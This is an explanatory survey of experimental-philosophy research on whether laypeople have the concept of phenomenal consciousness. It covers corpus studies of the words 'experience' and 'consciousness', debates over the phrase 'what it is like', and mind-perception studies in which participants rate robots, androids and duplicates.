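# Do laypeople and philosophers share the concept of phenomenal consciousness? The empirical evidence

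## What is phenomenal consciousness, and who is said to have the concept of it?

Phenomenal consciousness is the property a mental state has when there is something it is like to be in it. On the usual account, seeing a ripe tomato and stubbing a toe both have this property, and growing fingernails does not. The term comes from academic philosophy, but many of the philosophers and scientists who use it think it names something every conscious person already knows about. Since about 2007, experimental philosophers, who apply the methods of psychology to philosophical questions, have been testing that belief. Three of them, Justin Sytsma, Edouard Machery and Eyuphan Ozdemir, argue that most laypeople (people without philosophical training) do not have the concept. The dispute bears on whether consciousness poses a special problem for science and on what people mean when they tell a pollster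 that an AI system is or is not conscious.

Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* popularized the phrase "something it is like". A bat finds its way by echo, and presumably it has some experience of doing so. Nagel argued that we could know a great deal about the bat's nervous system and still not know what that experience is like. The particular way a state feels or appears to its subject, such as how red looks, is called a phenomenal quality, or quale (plural qualia). Michael Tye, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, separates four uses of that word. In the broadest, qualia are the felt aspects of experience that we can attend to, and Tye thinks it is difficult to deny that there are any. In the narrowest, they are also non-physical, impossible to put into words, and such that their subject cannot be wrong about them. Philosophers who say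 that qualia do not exist often have the narrow use in mind. The broad use is the relevant one here, because it would be unfair to ask whether laypeople believe in anything as elaborate as the narrow one.

"Conscious" has other meanings, and Ned Block drew the most influential distinction in 1995, between phenomenal and access consciousness. A state is access conscious when the information in it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. A driver who sees a red light and brakes has access to the colour of the light. Normally the driver also experiences red, so the two kinds of consciousness usually occur together, and philosophers dispute whether one can occur without the other. In *The methodological puzzle* (2018), Ian Phillips examines the hypothesis that a state is conscious only if its content is directly available to its subject. Even if that hypothesis is true, the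 concepts differ, because someone could understand what it is for a creature to pick up and use information about colour without having the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, argues that the respectable kinds of definition all fail, because the concept does not divide into simpler ones, its causal role is too contentious to define it by, and synonyms like "qualia" raise the same worries. He defines it by example instead. His positive examples include seeing black text on a page, running "Happy Birthday" through your head, feeling a jolt of fear after a near-accident on the road, dreaming, and craving a dessert. Some of his negative examples are bodily, like the absorption of fats in the intestine. The more instructive ones are mental, like your standing intention to stop for lunch at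 11:45, or your readiness to say "twenty-four" if someone asks for six times four, when you are thinking about neither. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, still defines it this way, contrasting the sting of a pinched hand with your knowledge five minutes ago that pomegranates are red.

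A definition by example works only if the audience identifies the right category. Schwitzgebel grants that he has committed himself to "a fairly strong claim about folk psychology" (the everyday understanding of minds), namely that a single obvious category fits his examples. That claim is empirical. If laypeople read his two lists and came away with several different ideas, or none, the definition would fail for them, and we might wonder whether philosophers agree about it because of their shared training.

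Philosophers disagree somewhat about what belongs on the lists. Perception, bodily sensation and felt emotion appear on nearly all of them. Schwitzgebel adds conscious thoughts, but Tye doubts that a thought has any feel of its own apart from the inner voice, images and emotions that come with it. Experimenters have mostly used the less disputed examples of seeing red and feeling pain.

### The obviousness claim

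Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, uses the term "obviousness claim" for the view that every conscious person notices that their experiences are phenomenal, and so has the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Its supporters tend to state it in passing. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey says we all know what consciousness is "in the privacy of our own minds", even if we cannot put it into words. The neuroscientist Christof Koch calls the definition of consciousness as experience "completely obvious". The philosopher Philip Goff concedes that the term is technical, but holds that the property is "part of our common-sense picture of the world". Wyrwa points out that for a long time nobody had any data on the matter.

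The claim matters in two places, one of which is the argument that phenomenal consciousness exists. Sytsma (2009), in *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness*, takes the unpopular position that it does not. The standard reply is that anyone who doubts it need only taste a potato chip. Sytsma says this reply has force because it appeals to common experience and requires no prior theory. But then the evidence should be just as plain to everyone else who eats potato chips. Reports from people who have the same experiences but have never studied the subject are better evidence than reports from philosophers, whose training may affect how they interpret what they taste. In *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, Sytsma (2018) derives the prediction that if phenomenal consciousness is obvious before any theory, laypeople should classify mental states roughly as philosophers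 do and treat the standard examples alike.

If the prediction fails, realists can no longer answer doubters by pointing to the potato chip example. Phenomenal consciousness could still be real, since people overlook plenty of real things, and Sytsma says he is addressing only one argument for its existence.

The claim also supports the standing of the hard problem, David Chalmers's name for explaining why experience accompanies physical processes in the brain. Chalmers contrasts it with the "easy" problems of explaining what the brain does, such as how it tells colours apart or produces a verbal report. Solving those may take a century, but we know what an answer would look like. Many philosophers feel that an answer of that kind would leave something out about experience. The best-known illustration, which Tye retells, is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical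 fact about colour vision from inside a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees a rose, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red.

Ozdemir (2022), in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, sets out the argument that stories of this kind are used to support. It says that phenomenal consciousness exists, that its existence creates a gap in what physical knowledge can tell us, and that there is therefore a matching gap in the world itself, which makes physicalism false. Ozdemir observes that philosophers defend the first two steps largely by appealing to intuitions, which they typically take to be widespread. If only people with a philosophy degree have these intuitions, philosophers need to defend those steps some other way.

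Chalmers has since posed the meta-problem, which is the question of why people think that consciousness is a problem. Answering it means explaining problem intuitions, which are inclinations to judge that consciousness is non-physical or hard to explain. Researchers can study the causes of these intuitions without deciding whether they are correct. Chalmers believes that they are common well beyond philosophy. In a commentary on his paper, Irvine replies that Chalmers and many others adopt the universality of at least some problem intuitions as a working assumption, and that the opposite assumption deserves to be taken just as seriously as a starting point. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) make the same point in *No Problem* by asking who the "we" is in "why we think that there is a problem". According to Wyrwa, they reason that people have to recognise the phenomenal side of experience before they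 can find it puzzling.

Sytsma notes in *Pain Judgments and T-Tests* that Daniel Dennett, the best-known sceptic about phenomenal consciousness, assumed as readily as Chalmers that the concept is part of folk psychology. A sceptic who wants to rid ordinary people of an illusion has to assume that they have it. The debate is therefore not between believers and sceptics, with the experiments supporting the sceptics.

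### Three ways of having a concept

Whether laypeople have the concept of phenomenal consciousness depends largely on what counts as having a concept. A person has an explicit concept of something if they have a word for it. Laypeople don't generally use the term "phenomenal consciousness", but some everyday expression might have the same meaning. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, lists the terms that philosophers use for the felt component, including "quale", "what-it's-likeness" and the everyday word "experience". Schwitzgebel thinks that "experience" in normal English often refers to phenomenal consciousness.

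An implicit concept shows only in how someone sorts cases. Most English speakers, for example, put adverbs in the right places without being able to say what an adverb is. Wyrwa allows that a layperson's grasp of phenomenal consciousness may be tacit in this way, and Sytsma asks whether ordinary people have the "(perhaps implicit)" concept. Most of the experiments test for an implicit concept by looking for a pattern in people's attributions, their judgements that some being has or can have a given mental state. The best-known experiment compares what people say about whether a simple robot sees red with what they say about whether it feels pain.

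Other concepts are learnable, and people grasp them once someone explains them. Schwitzgebel's example is teaching "pink" to a woman whose language has no word for it. You show her a pink shirt, mention cherry blossom and ham, and contrast these with medium reds and pale blues. She soon sorts new things correctly, and may be baffled that anyone could deny that pink things exist.

The obviousness claim as Wyrwa states it is that people have already noticed something, so it requires at least an implicit concept, not merely a learnable one. Children can learn what a prime number is in an afternoon, but it does not follow that primes were already obvious to them. Schwitzgebel's own position requires more than a learnable concept but less than an implicit one. The category must be so natural that a few examples are enough to bring it to mind, whether or not people used it before. An experiment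 in which laypeople fail to sort states as philosophers do could therefore be evidence against an implicit concept without undermining Schwitzgebel's position. Successfully teaching people the concept would not prove that they already had it, because they may have acquired it from the lesson.

Whether laypeople have the concept of phenomenal consciousness is a separate question from whether they have experiences, which no one in the debate denies. A person without the concept can still have a toothache. Sytsma's doubts about phenomenal consciousness apply to philosophers as much as to anyone else, and he accepts that people taste the salt on a chip and are aware of tasting it. He questions whether laypeople also take the taste to be a quality of a mental state, as he says they must to have the philosophers' concept. Someone could notice the taste every time and think of it as a quality of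 the chip.

Sytsma's standard is rather demanding. A woman who thinks the red she sees is on the tomato can still tell that she is experiencing the tomato and not the release of her growth hormones. She lacks the concept by Sytsma's standard but may well have it by Schwitzgebel's, which requires only that she pick out the experiences, wherever she thinks the redness is. Evidence that people locate colours in objects and pains in body parts therefore counts more against their having the concept in Sytsma's sense than in Schwitzgebel's.

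### How to read the numbers

Most of the experiments are questionnaires. Participants read a vignette, a story of a few lines about a person or robot, and then answer a question such as whether the robot saw red. They usually answer on a seven-point scale, where 1 means "clearly no", 4 means "not sure" and 7 means "clearly yes". Sytsma prefers this scale to a simpler yes-or-no answer because it lets people express doubt and degrees of confidence.

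The researchers then average the answers and ask whether the mean differs from 4 by more than chance would explain. The usual tool is a one-sample t-test. It divides the distance between the mean and the midpoint by the standard error, a measure of how much a mean would wobble from one sample to the next:

t = (M − 4) / (s / √n)

Here M is the mean answer, s the standard deviation (how widely the answers spread) and n the number of participants. In Sytsma's example, 49 students judged whether an injured person, too distracted to notice any pain, was still in pain. On this scale, low numbers meant yes. The mean was 2.57 and the standard deviation 1.67, so t is −1.43 divided by 0.24, or about −6. If the true average in the population were at or above the midpoint, a result this extreme would occur less than once in a million samples. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when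 that probability is below 0.05.

A statistically significant difference can be small. With enough participants, a mean of 3.9 would differ significantly from the midpoint of 4, but a tenth of a point is too little to support a theory of the folk mind. In Sytsma's example the gap is large, about 0.86 standard deviations, and 41 of the 49 students answered on the same side of the midpoint. Such counts are useful because a mean alone doesn't show how the answers are distributed. If half of a group circles 1 and the other half circles 7, the mean is 4 even though no one was unsure.

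Wyrwa objects that averaging assumes the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4, when the answers may only show an order, like finishing places in a race. Sytsma agrees that this assumption is controversial, but replies that tests that don't rely on it very often lead to comparable conclusions. That seems right when most people's answers fall clearly on one side of the scale, but the objection is stronger when the mean is close to 4.

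*Intuitions about Mental States*, Machery's recruitment notice for a study of this type, describes a common design in which researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four groups. Each group judges one of two mental states in either a robot or a human, so no participant judges both states in the robot. Participants therefore cannot adjust one answer to fit another, and because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, a difference between them is probably due to the question. But a concept is something an individual has, and a difference between group means does not show how any one participant would have sorted the two states.

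The definition of "layperson" depends on the study. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma describes laypeople as having little or no training in philosophy or consciousness studies. For the study of unfelt pain, he began with 54 students and excluded five who had more than minimal training in philosophy or psychology. The remaining students were 19.6 years old on average, and his target population was English speakers in North America. Because the obviousness claim is about every conscious person, a sample like this can be evidence against it but cannot establish it.

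## Is there an everyday word for it?

Experimental philosophers usually study a concept through the everyday word for it. To learn how people think about knowledge, they might describe someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock, and ask whether that person knows what time it is. People can answer without training because everyone uses the word "know". Experimenters can ask about phenomenal consciousness this way only if ordinary English has a word for it. Reuter argues in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that it has none, and calls this "the problem of a missing folk term".

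A missing word would also weaken the claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious. People have names for pain, anger and dreams, and if phenomenal consciousness were as obvious to them, we might expect them to have named it too. Many philosophers assume they have. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) uses "experience" more or less as a synonym for phenomenal consciousness. If Schwitzgebel is right that the word often has this meaning in normal English too, laypeople have an explicit concept of phenomenal consciousness and the dispute is nearly settled.

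### "Consciousness"

The most direct candidate is "consciousness". David Carmel and Mark Sprevak hold that it belongs to everyday talk, since we speak of a boxer who is unconscious, a woman who wasn't conscious of a passing pedestrian, and the "conscious experience" of smelling a rose. Reuter replies, "People do not talk like that. Philosophers talk like that." He grants that people call a boxer unconscious, but there the word means that he isn't awake and responsive. The pedestrian example also sounds ordinary, but it means only that the woman failed to notice someone, which is closer to access consciousness. Only the rose example is clearly about how something feels, and it sounds more like philosophy than everyday speech.

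Reuter supports his reply with counts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of about a billion words from magazines, blogs, subtitles, academic articles and other sources. "Consciousness" occurs 21,011 times, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs. The rest amount to about eight per million words, and many of the uses mean only being awake. He also searched a database of tens of thousands of conversations between children or adolescents and their caregivers. The children said "hurt" 4,348 times, "angry" 718 times and "itch" 43 times. He found only one use of "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story aloud.

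The word is also fairly new. According to Hacker's *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, the ancients had no such term, and the Latin verb *conscio* meant knowing something well or sharing the knowledge with someone else. The ancients still asked a related question, how we know our own perceptions and thoughts.

Reuter explains the gap by saying that people mostly use what psychologists call basic-level terms, such as "chair" rather than "furniture". In the corpus, "anger" and "joy" each occur about twice as often as "emotion", and consciousness is an even wider category, since it includes emotions, bodily sensations and perceptions. The pattern has exceptions ("animal" is more common than "horse" or "cat"), but the explanation is plausible. It also weakens any inference from the missing word to a missing concept. "Living being" occurs only 354 times in the same corpus, and no one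 would conclude that Americans cannot tell the living from the dead. But they have "alive" for that purpose, so the comparison supports the obviousness claim only if some other common word serves the same purpose for consciousness.

### "Experience"

"Experience" is a better candidate, because people use it some twenty times as often as "consciousness" outside academic writing. Sytsma and Eugen Fischer, another philosopher, investigated what people mean by it. Dictionaries give the noun two main senses. The first, which has no plural, is knowledge or skill, or the practice that produced it, as in "ten years' experience in sales". The second, which has a plural, is an event that someone lived through, usually one that affected them. A few dictionaries add a mental sense, which seems to come from religious and philosophical writing.

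Sytsma and Fischer randomly sampled 100 uses of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from each of three sources: the non-academic sections of the corpus, its academic section, and articles published since 1990 in ten leading philosophy journals. They independently sorted the 600 uses by meaning, reading each in context. Their categories for the noun were knowledge or skill, events, mental states or episodes, and the shared past of a community, with another set for the verb. They agreed on the broad category 93 per cent of the time, discussed their disagreements, and dropped ten uses that remained ambiguous and two duplicates.

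The share of uses in which the noun referred to a mental state or episode was as follows.

| Where the uses came from | "experience" | "experiences" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic English | 3% (3 of 98) | 2% (2 of 97) |
| Academic writing | 13% (13 of 100) | 5% (5 of 96) |
| Philosophy journals | 35% (35 of 100) | 75% (73 of 97) |
| Philosophy of mind articles only | 66% (19 of 29) | 86% (37 of 43) |

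In the non-academic sample, "experience" meant knowledge, skill or their source 44 per cent of the time and an event 41 per cent of the time, while "experiences" meant events in 94 per cent of cases. Even the five exceptions were hardly everyday talk. Three came from a psychiatrist and two professors, one came from a discussion of a philosopher's work on near-death experiences, and one concerned a central text of Sikhism. If anything, these figures overstate how often the words are used in the philosophers' sense, because "mental state or episode" is a wider category than "phenomenally conscious state".

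The samples are small, though. If 3 per cent of all ordinary uses of "experience" had the philosophers' meaning, a sample of 98 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty, and 3 per cent of the corpus's non-academic uses comes to nearly 5,000. So the study can show that the meaning is uncommon, but not that it is absent. The coders were also testing their own hypothesis, and they could presumably tell whether a passage came from a philosophy journal or a magazine. Their agreement with each other shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but coders can do that with a flawed scheme. Still, bias would have to be very strong to produce the gap between 2 and 75 per cent.

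It is harder to separate events from mental episodes. One woman in an older corpus says of a water birth that "it was a great experience". Sytsma and Fischer take her to be talking about the birth itself, which she enjoyed. They took the example from the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who holds in *Experience, evidence, and sense* (2010) that this modern sense of the word refers to people's subjective awareness of what is happening to them. Eleven of the 98 ordinary uses of "experience" went into a subcategory for the way an event strikes or affects someone, and a reader who agrees with Wierzbicka might well reclassify some of those as mental episodes. But on either reading, people use the word for occasions that stand out. They call a water birth an experience, but few would say the same of glancing at a red mug, which philosophers would consider just as good an example.

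The evidence on the verb is less favourable to Sytsma and Fischer. Several dictionaries list feeling an emotion or sensation among its ordinary senses, and 3 of the 12 verbs in the non-academic samples referred to mental states, one of them in a sentence about the paranoia that some people "experience". Twelve cases are too few to support a percentage, but they suggest it is an overstatement to say that non-academic English never uses "experience" for mental states. In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, Chalmers (2020) observes that one can experience both disappointment and a concert, and says that in his dialect a single notion of phenomenal consciousness covers both. Sytsma and Fischer answer that a concert is a public event, and that going to one involves a good deal besides seeing and hearing.

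Chalmers was responding to a finding by Sytsma and Ozdemir, who had asked laypeople whether a robot "experienced red" and got much the same answers as for "saw red". He conceded that the two phrases were closer than he had thought, but added that most words in this area have several meanings, so lacking an unambiguous word does not show that people lack the concept. That seems right, but it is a weaker defense of the claim about the word, because if the phenomenal meaning were one of several common ones, it should have turned up in the samples along with the others.

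Sytsma and Fischer suggest that philosophers misjudge the ordinary meaning of "experience", despite being fluent speakers, because they slide from one sense to another without noticing. They admit this is speculative. Someone who says that skydiving was an exhilarating experience is talking about the jump, but attention easily shifts to the exhilaration, and a philosopher who already thinks of emotions as phenomenal states will then hear "experience" as a name for one. Sytsma and Fischer find a similar slide in David Lewis, who begins with the saying that experience is the best teacher, which is ordinarily about learning by doing. Within a few lines he turns it into the claim that you cannot know what an experience is like until you have had it, no matter how much science you know.

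### Other languages

The obviousness claim is about every conscious person, so evidence from English can settle only part of it. In *“Experience” in John Searle’s account of the mind*, Wierzbicka (2006) argues that "experience" often cannot be translated even into other European languages without distorting its meaning. In *Experience, evidence, and sense*, she traces the word's cultural meanings to British empiricism. In *From ‘Consciousness’ to ‘I Think, I Feel, I Know’*, Wierzbicka (2019) says "consciousness" has the same translation problem and tells Chalmers that anyone who wants to talk about human beings in general should use words that do translate, such as "think", "know" and "feel".

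Those three belong to a list of 65 meanings that, according to Wierzbicka and her colleague Cliff Goddard, all or most languages have words for. Wierzbicka's *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later* recounts how specialists in many languages tested the growing list over about three decades. She also claims that no word in English or any other known language covers both what one sees and what one feels. Chalmers's remark about disappointment and concerts was a reply to this claim.

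The lack of an exact translation is weak evidence by itself, because a word with as many senses as "experience" will seldom have a single counterpart in another language. German, for example, uses *Erfahrung* for the knowledge one gains and *Erlebnis* for the episode one lives through, and nobody thinks Germans lack either idea. The claim about seeing and feeling would be stronger evidence if true, because it concerns the grouping that the philosophers' concept requires. A defender of the obviousness claim would then have to explain why so many peoples noticed the same feature of their lives without naming it.

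### "What it is like"

People can also express a concept with a phrase. Philosophers' favourite phrase for phenomenal consciousness, "what it is like", consists entirely of everyday words, and people often talk about what it is like to be famous or to lose a parent. If they mean what Nagel meant by the phrase, they already talk about phenomenal consciousness.

Farrell (2016), in *‘What it is Like’ Talk is not Technical Talk*, argues that philosophers use "what it is like" in its everyday sense. He points out that Nagel identified and explained "subjective character" as a technical term but used "what it is like" without comment, as Bertrand Russell had in 1926. Farrell also found non-philosophers using the phrase before Nagel did, some of them before Russell. A writer in 1891 remarked that someone did not know what it is like to be scorched by lightning. In a 1912 translation of Chekhov's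 *The Sea-gull*, Nina asks a famous author what fame is like, and then what sensations it gives him. A 1938 newspaper reported a blind man's regret that he had lost his sight too early to remember what it is like to see.

Owesen (2021) argues for the opposite view in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*. He calls a meaning technical if it is specific to a theoretical community and not widely known outside it. He argues that "what it is like" has several other meanings, which are enough to account for lay use. People can use it to ask for an evaluation (the film was exciting) or a plain description (Norway has fjords), or to note a resemblance (lemon tastes like lime). "Knowing what it's like" can mean being able to imagine, remember or recognise something. When researchers told laypeople the story of Mary, the colour scientist who has never seen red, one participant explained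 her ignorance by writing that it is impossible to imagine a colour you have never seen.

Owesen rereads nine lay examples in this way, six of them Farrell's, with mixed success. The lightning example may only be about how dreadful the lightning is. Nina's question is harder to reinterpret because she asks about sensations outright. Owesen has to suppose that she wants to know whether fame makes people feel superior in some purely functional sense of "feel". He says the blind man misses being able to imagine seeing. That is a fair reading, but it is hard to say what the man cannot imagine without mentioning the experience of seeing.

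Owesen grants that these readings can be possible without being correct. To show that they are correct, he relies mainly on an argument about philosophers. David Lewis, Alex Byrne and others have called the phrase technical, and if it were ordinary, he says, nobody could explain their mistake. Farrell had already offered an explanation. Taken literally, the phrase seems to be about similarity, which is plainly not what philosophers mean, and it became common in their writing only after Nagel's paper, so it is natural to suppose that Nagel coined it. Students' difficulty with the phrase does not help the argument either. Gottlieb (2020), in *Replies to Commentators*, concedes that students struggle with it, but observes that undergraduates find much of philosophy difficult, and hardly because all of it is technical.

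Owesen's best point, though a smaller one, is that most of us, asked what it was like to walk down the street, would answer "nothing in particular", whereas philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness think there was still something it was like. Laypeople tend to use "what it is like", and the noun "experience", for unusual things such as fame and lightning. Of Farrell's examples, the blind man's regret comes closest to ordinary seeing. Neither Farrell nor Owesen has therefore shown whether laypeople mean what Nagel meant. Lay use of the phrase is weak evidence that laypeople have the concept, and an experimenter who puts "what it is like" in a questionnaire cannot assume that participants will understand it as philosophers do.

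### A concept without a word

Sytsma and Fischer looked for other candidates with a computer model that measures how similarly words are used in two large online encyclopedias of philosophy. Among the dozen terms closest to "experience", the only familiar nouns besides its variants were "perception", "awareness" and "sensation". In ordinary English, the first two are about noticing and knowing. "Sensation" is about feeling, but people do not normally apply it to seeing a colour.

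"Feel" has the same limitation. Reuter considers "feeling" perhaps the most promising everyday term, and Wierzbicka's list suggests that most languages have an equivalent for the verb. In standard use, we feel pain, sadness, an itch or the cold of a railing, but not the red of a tomato or the sound of a trumpet. Laypeople may therefore have an explicit concept that covers a large part of what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness but leaves out sight and hearing. We can't tell from a word count whether this is the philosophers' concept with some members missing or a different concept.

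The corpus evidence makes it very unlikely that laypeople commonly have an explicit concept of phenomenal consciousness that they express with "consciousness" or "experience". Sytsma and Fischer go further. They argue that an obvious feature of mental life would have a name, so the lack of one is a reason to doubt that people have the concept, and even that the feature exists. The argument depends on its first premise, which is doubtful. People name the distinctions they need to draw in conversation, and they seldom have a practical need to group seeing, itching and grieving together and separate them from digestion.

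Sytsma and Fischer accept that the concept might be implicit, or that another language might have a word for it. They claim only that the burden of proof has shifted, which is reasonable because the argument used to start from the everyday meaning of "experience". Counting words cannot reveal an implicit concept, so most experimenters study attributions instead.

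## Do people sort mental states as philosophers do?

People may have an implicit concept of phenomenal consciousness even though English has no everyday word for it. To look for one, experimenters ask in ordinary words whether a frog can feel hunger, whether a baby can plan and whether a robot can feel pain, and then check which answers go together. If people think that hunger, pain and seeing red have something important in common, they should tend to attribute all three to some beings and none to others. Reuter calls this the "extensional bottom-up strategy", because it starts from the particular states that fall under a concept and works up to the concept.

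Philosophers usually recognise two marks of the mental, phenomenality and intentionality. A state is intentional if it is about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. Many philosophers think that a pain is purely phenomenal and a belief purely intentional, but that a desire or a visual experience is both. If laypeople sort mental states the same way, they should separate pain from belief, but where they place seeing will depend on which mark they attend to.

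*How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (Sytsma and Machery, 2009) sets two conditions for evidence that laypeople have the concept. Laypeople must ascribe the states that philosophers call phenomenal to some agents and not to others, and they must not do so merely because the agents behave or function differently. Someone who had never thought about experience could still deny that a stone is in pain, because stones don't wince. Sytsma and Machery add that a person could have the concept and rely on wincing to apply it, but her answers wouldn't show that she had it.

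### Experience and Agency

The first large study seemed to find the philosophers' distinction. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner showed more than 1,200 people pairs of characters online and asked which had more of a given capacity, for instance whether a frog or a fetus was more capable of feeling hunger. The 13 characters included a baby, an adult, a dead person, animals, a robot and God, and the questions covered 18 capacities.

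The researchers turned the comparisons into a table with a row for each character, a column for each capacity and an average score in each cell. They then ran a principal component analysis, which looks for columns that rise and fall together. It does so by building a weighted sum of the columns:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈x₁₈

Here the x's are one character's scores on the 18 capacities, put on a common scale, and the w's are weights whose squares add up to 1. The analysis finds the weights that make C vary as much as possible across characters. Suppose the baby and the frog score high on hunger, pain and fear, while God and the robot score low on all three. Those capacities will then get large weights in the same sum, because adding them together spreads the characters out. The analysis then builds a second sum that spreads the characters out as much as possible while being uncorrelated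 with the first, and so on. Researchers decide how many of these sums, or dimensions, to keep. They usually adjust them so that each capacity is associated mainly with one dimension. They then name each dimension based on the capacities most strongly associated with it.

Gray and colleagues kept two dimensions, which they named Experience and Agency. Hunger, fear, pain and pleasure went with Experience, and self-control, planning and memory with Agency. This looks much like the line between phenomenal and intentional states. Experience alone accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the two dimensions together for 97 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because averaging over many participants removes most of their disagreements, and having only 13 characters makes finer distinctions hard to detect.

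The researchers also chose the names of the dimensions. One of the 18 capacities was consciousness, and if participants had used that word for whatever hunger and pain have in common, it should have been clearly associated with Experience. But Malle (2019) points out in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* that it was associated about equally with both dimensions, as were personality and embarrassment. A more serious problem is that the list contained no perceptual capacities, so the study could not show whether laypeople, like philosophers, put seeing red in the same category as pain.

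### From a dimension to a concept

Even a clean dimension would not show that people have a matching concept. A survey about which countries have reindeer, saunas and ice hockey would probably produce a strong dimension, because all three are more common where it is cold, but nobody has a concept whose instances are those three things. Similarly, hunger, pain and fear might go together because people believe that all of them require a living body. Someone could hold that belief about what causes these states without ever noticing that there is something it is like to be in them. It is also risky to infer from the lack of a shared dimension that people lack a concept. Measles and malaria mostly occur in different places, yet everyone knows that both are diseases.

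The dimension may also not describe how any individual sorts mental states. Each participant in the study by Gray and colleagues judged a single capacity, such as hunger, in one pair of characters after another, so no participant compared hunger with pain or planning. The researchers derived the grouping from averages of different people's answers, but an implicit concept is supposed to be something a person has.

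### Seeing goes with remembering

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, changed the design so that each participant rated one being, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, including seeing. As Reuter recounts, they found three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. Body included hunger, pain and fear; heart included pride, embarrassment and feeling disrespected; and mind included seeing, remembering and making choices.

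Once the list included seeing, people grouped it with memory and choice, not with pain. This is a problem for the idea that Experience is the same as the philosophers' concept. Sytsma cites a similar split from his best-known experiment with Machery, in which participants said that a simple robot saw red but denied that it felt pain.

Malle got very similar results with other capacities and other beings. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a human adult, a rabbit and a city council, on 28 capacities. He also found three dimensions. Affect included hunger, pain, anger and joy; Moral and Mental Regulation included shame, obligations, deliberating and choosing; and Reality Interaction included perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. In a larger study with 415 participants and 54 capacities, seeing again belonged to Reality Interaction, along with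 learning, moving and communicating.

Taste, however, went with hunger and pain. To a philosopher, the taste of coffee and the look of a ripe tomato are equally good examples of phenomenal qualities, but Malle's students put taste and perceiving in different groups. So laypeople don't simply separate perception from bodily feeling. Malle suggests that they group mental capacities by what those capacities do. Perceiving something, coming to know it, remembering it and telling someone about it go together as stages of a creature's dealings with the world. If he is right, people group seeing with remembering because of what seeing does, and how seeing feels has little influence.

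The division between bodily sensation and cognition is much better established than any particular number of dimensions, including three. To decide how many dimensions to keep, Malle mainly used a sensible safeguard. He shuffled the ratings at random hundreds of times, ran the analysis on the shuffled data, and kept only the dimensions that were at least as large as those produced by chance. This usually gave about three, but simpler rules often gave more, between six and thirteen in one study. When he asked which capacities people would want a robot to have, three dimensions largely fitted the answers in two samples, but only five made good sense of the answers in a third. The dimensions also depend on which beings people are asked about. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* examines how American adults think about infants and children, and it reports one dimension for social connection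 and another for negative emotions like distress and frustration, neither with any obvious precedent in earlier work. It also finds the familiar division between bodily sensation and cognition, however many dimensions the researchers extracted.

Finding three dimensions may not count against the philosophers' concept. Reuter observes that if some states are phenomenal, some intentional and some both, three groups are about what we should expect. Emotions, which dominate the heart dimension, are plausible examples of states that are both. Pride, for instance, has a feel, and one is proud of something. But seeing is also both phenomenal and intentional, so by the same reasoning people should group it with pride, and they group it with remembering instead. Reuter accepts that this is the more worrying result.

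### Dreams and mental pictures

The evidence that best supports the obviousness claim comes from states in which people seem to see things that are not there. Malle's list included vividly imagining something, and Ozdemir asked about dreaming. Reuter reports that people grouped both states more closely with phenomenal states like pain than they grouped seeing with those states. He also cites Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, who repeated Ozdemir's questions with a much more international sample.

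They recruited 886 people from over 100 countries by advertising a free personality test. Of these, 482 imagined that scientists had scanned them and built an android duplicate, with a computer simulation of their brain inside an artificial body. The other 404 imagined a physical duplicate, copied molecule by molecule. Everyone then rated 25 statements about what the duplicate would be capable of, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The chapter's *Supplemental Materials* list the average answers, some of which are below.

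| The duplicate would ... | Android | Physical duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 |
| experience sights and sounds | 5.50 | 5.47 |
| understand English | 5.81 | 5.46 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| have dreams when asleep | 3.98 | 4.41 |

People were about as confident that the duplicate would see colours as that it would understand English, and it made almost no difference what the duplicate was made of. They were less sure about pain, and less sure still if the body was artificial. Dreaming resembles pain in both respects, although the difference between the two duplicates is statistically reliable only for pain. (With 25 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so Sytsma and Snater raised the bar accordingly, and dreaming narrowly failed to clear it.)

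Sytsma and Snater also grouped the statements by cluster analysis. This method measures how differently people answered each pair of statements, joins the closest pair into a unit, and repeats this until all the statements form a single tree. They built the tree in four ways. Each time, pain was on a different main branch from seeing colours, and experiencing sights and sounds was right beside seeing colours. Pain and seeing colours were also separated among the 102 native English speakers from North America who had little or no philosophical training. "Conscious" was near self-awareness and free will, which supports the chapter's suggestion that people mostly use the word for being awake, aware and in control.

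We should be cautious about relying on the cluster trees. Sytsma and Snater tested whether their data formed clusters at all, and the data scored 0.59, where randomly scattered data would score about 0.5. Only 41 per cent of those who completed the attention check passed it, although pain and colour remained separate in the answers of those who did.

Reuter interprets the results on dreaming and imagining hopefully. He thinks people may well regard experiences of colour and sound as the same sort of thing as pain, but show this only when they attend to what is going on inside a mind. Normally a question about seeing red makes them think of a red object. In a dream there is no actual red object, so perhaps they think of the experience instead.

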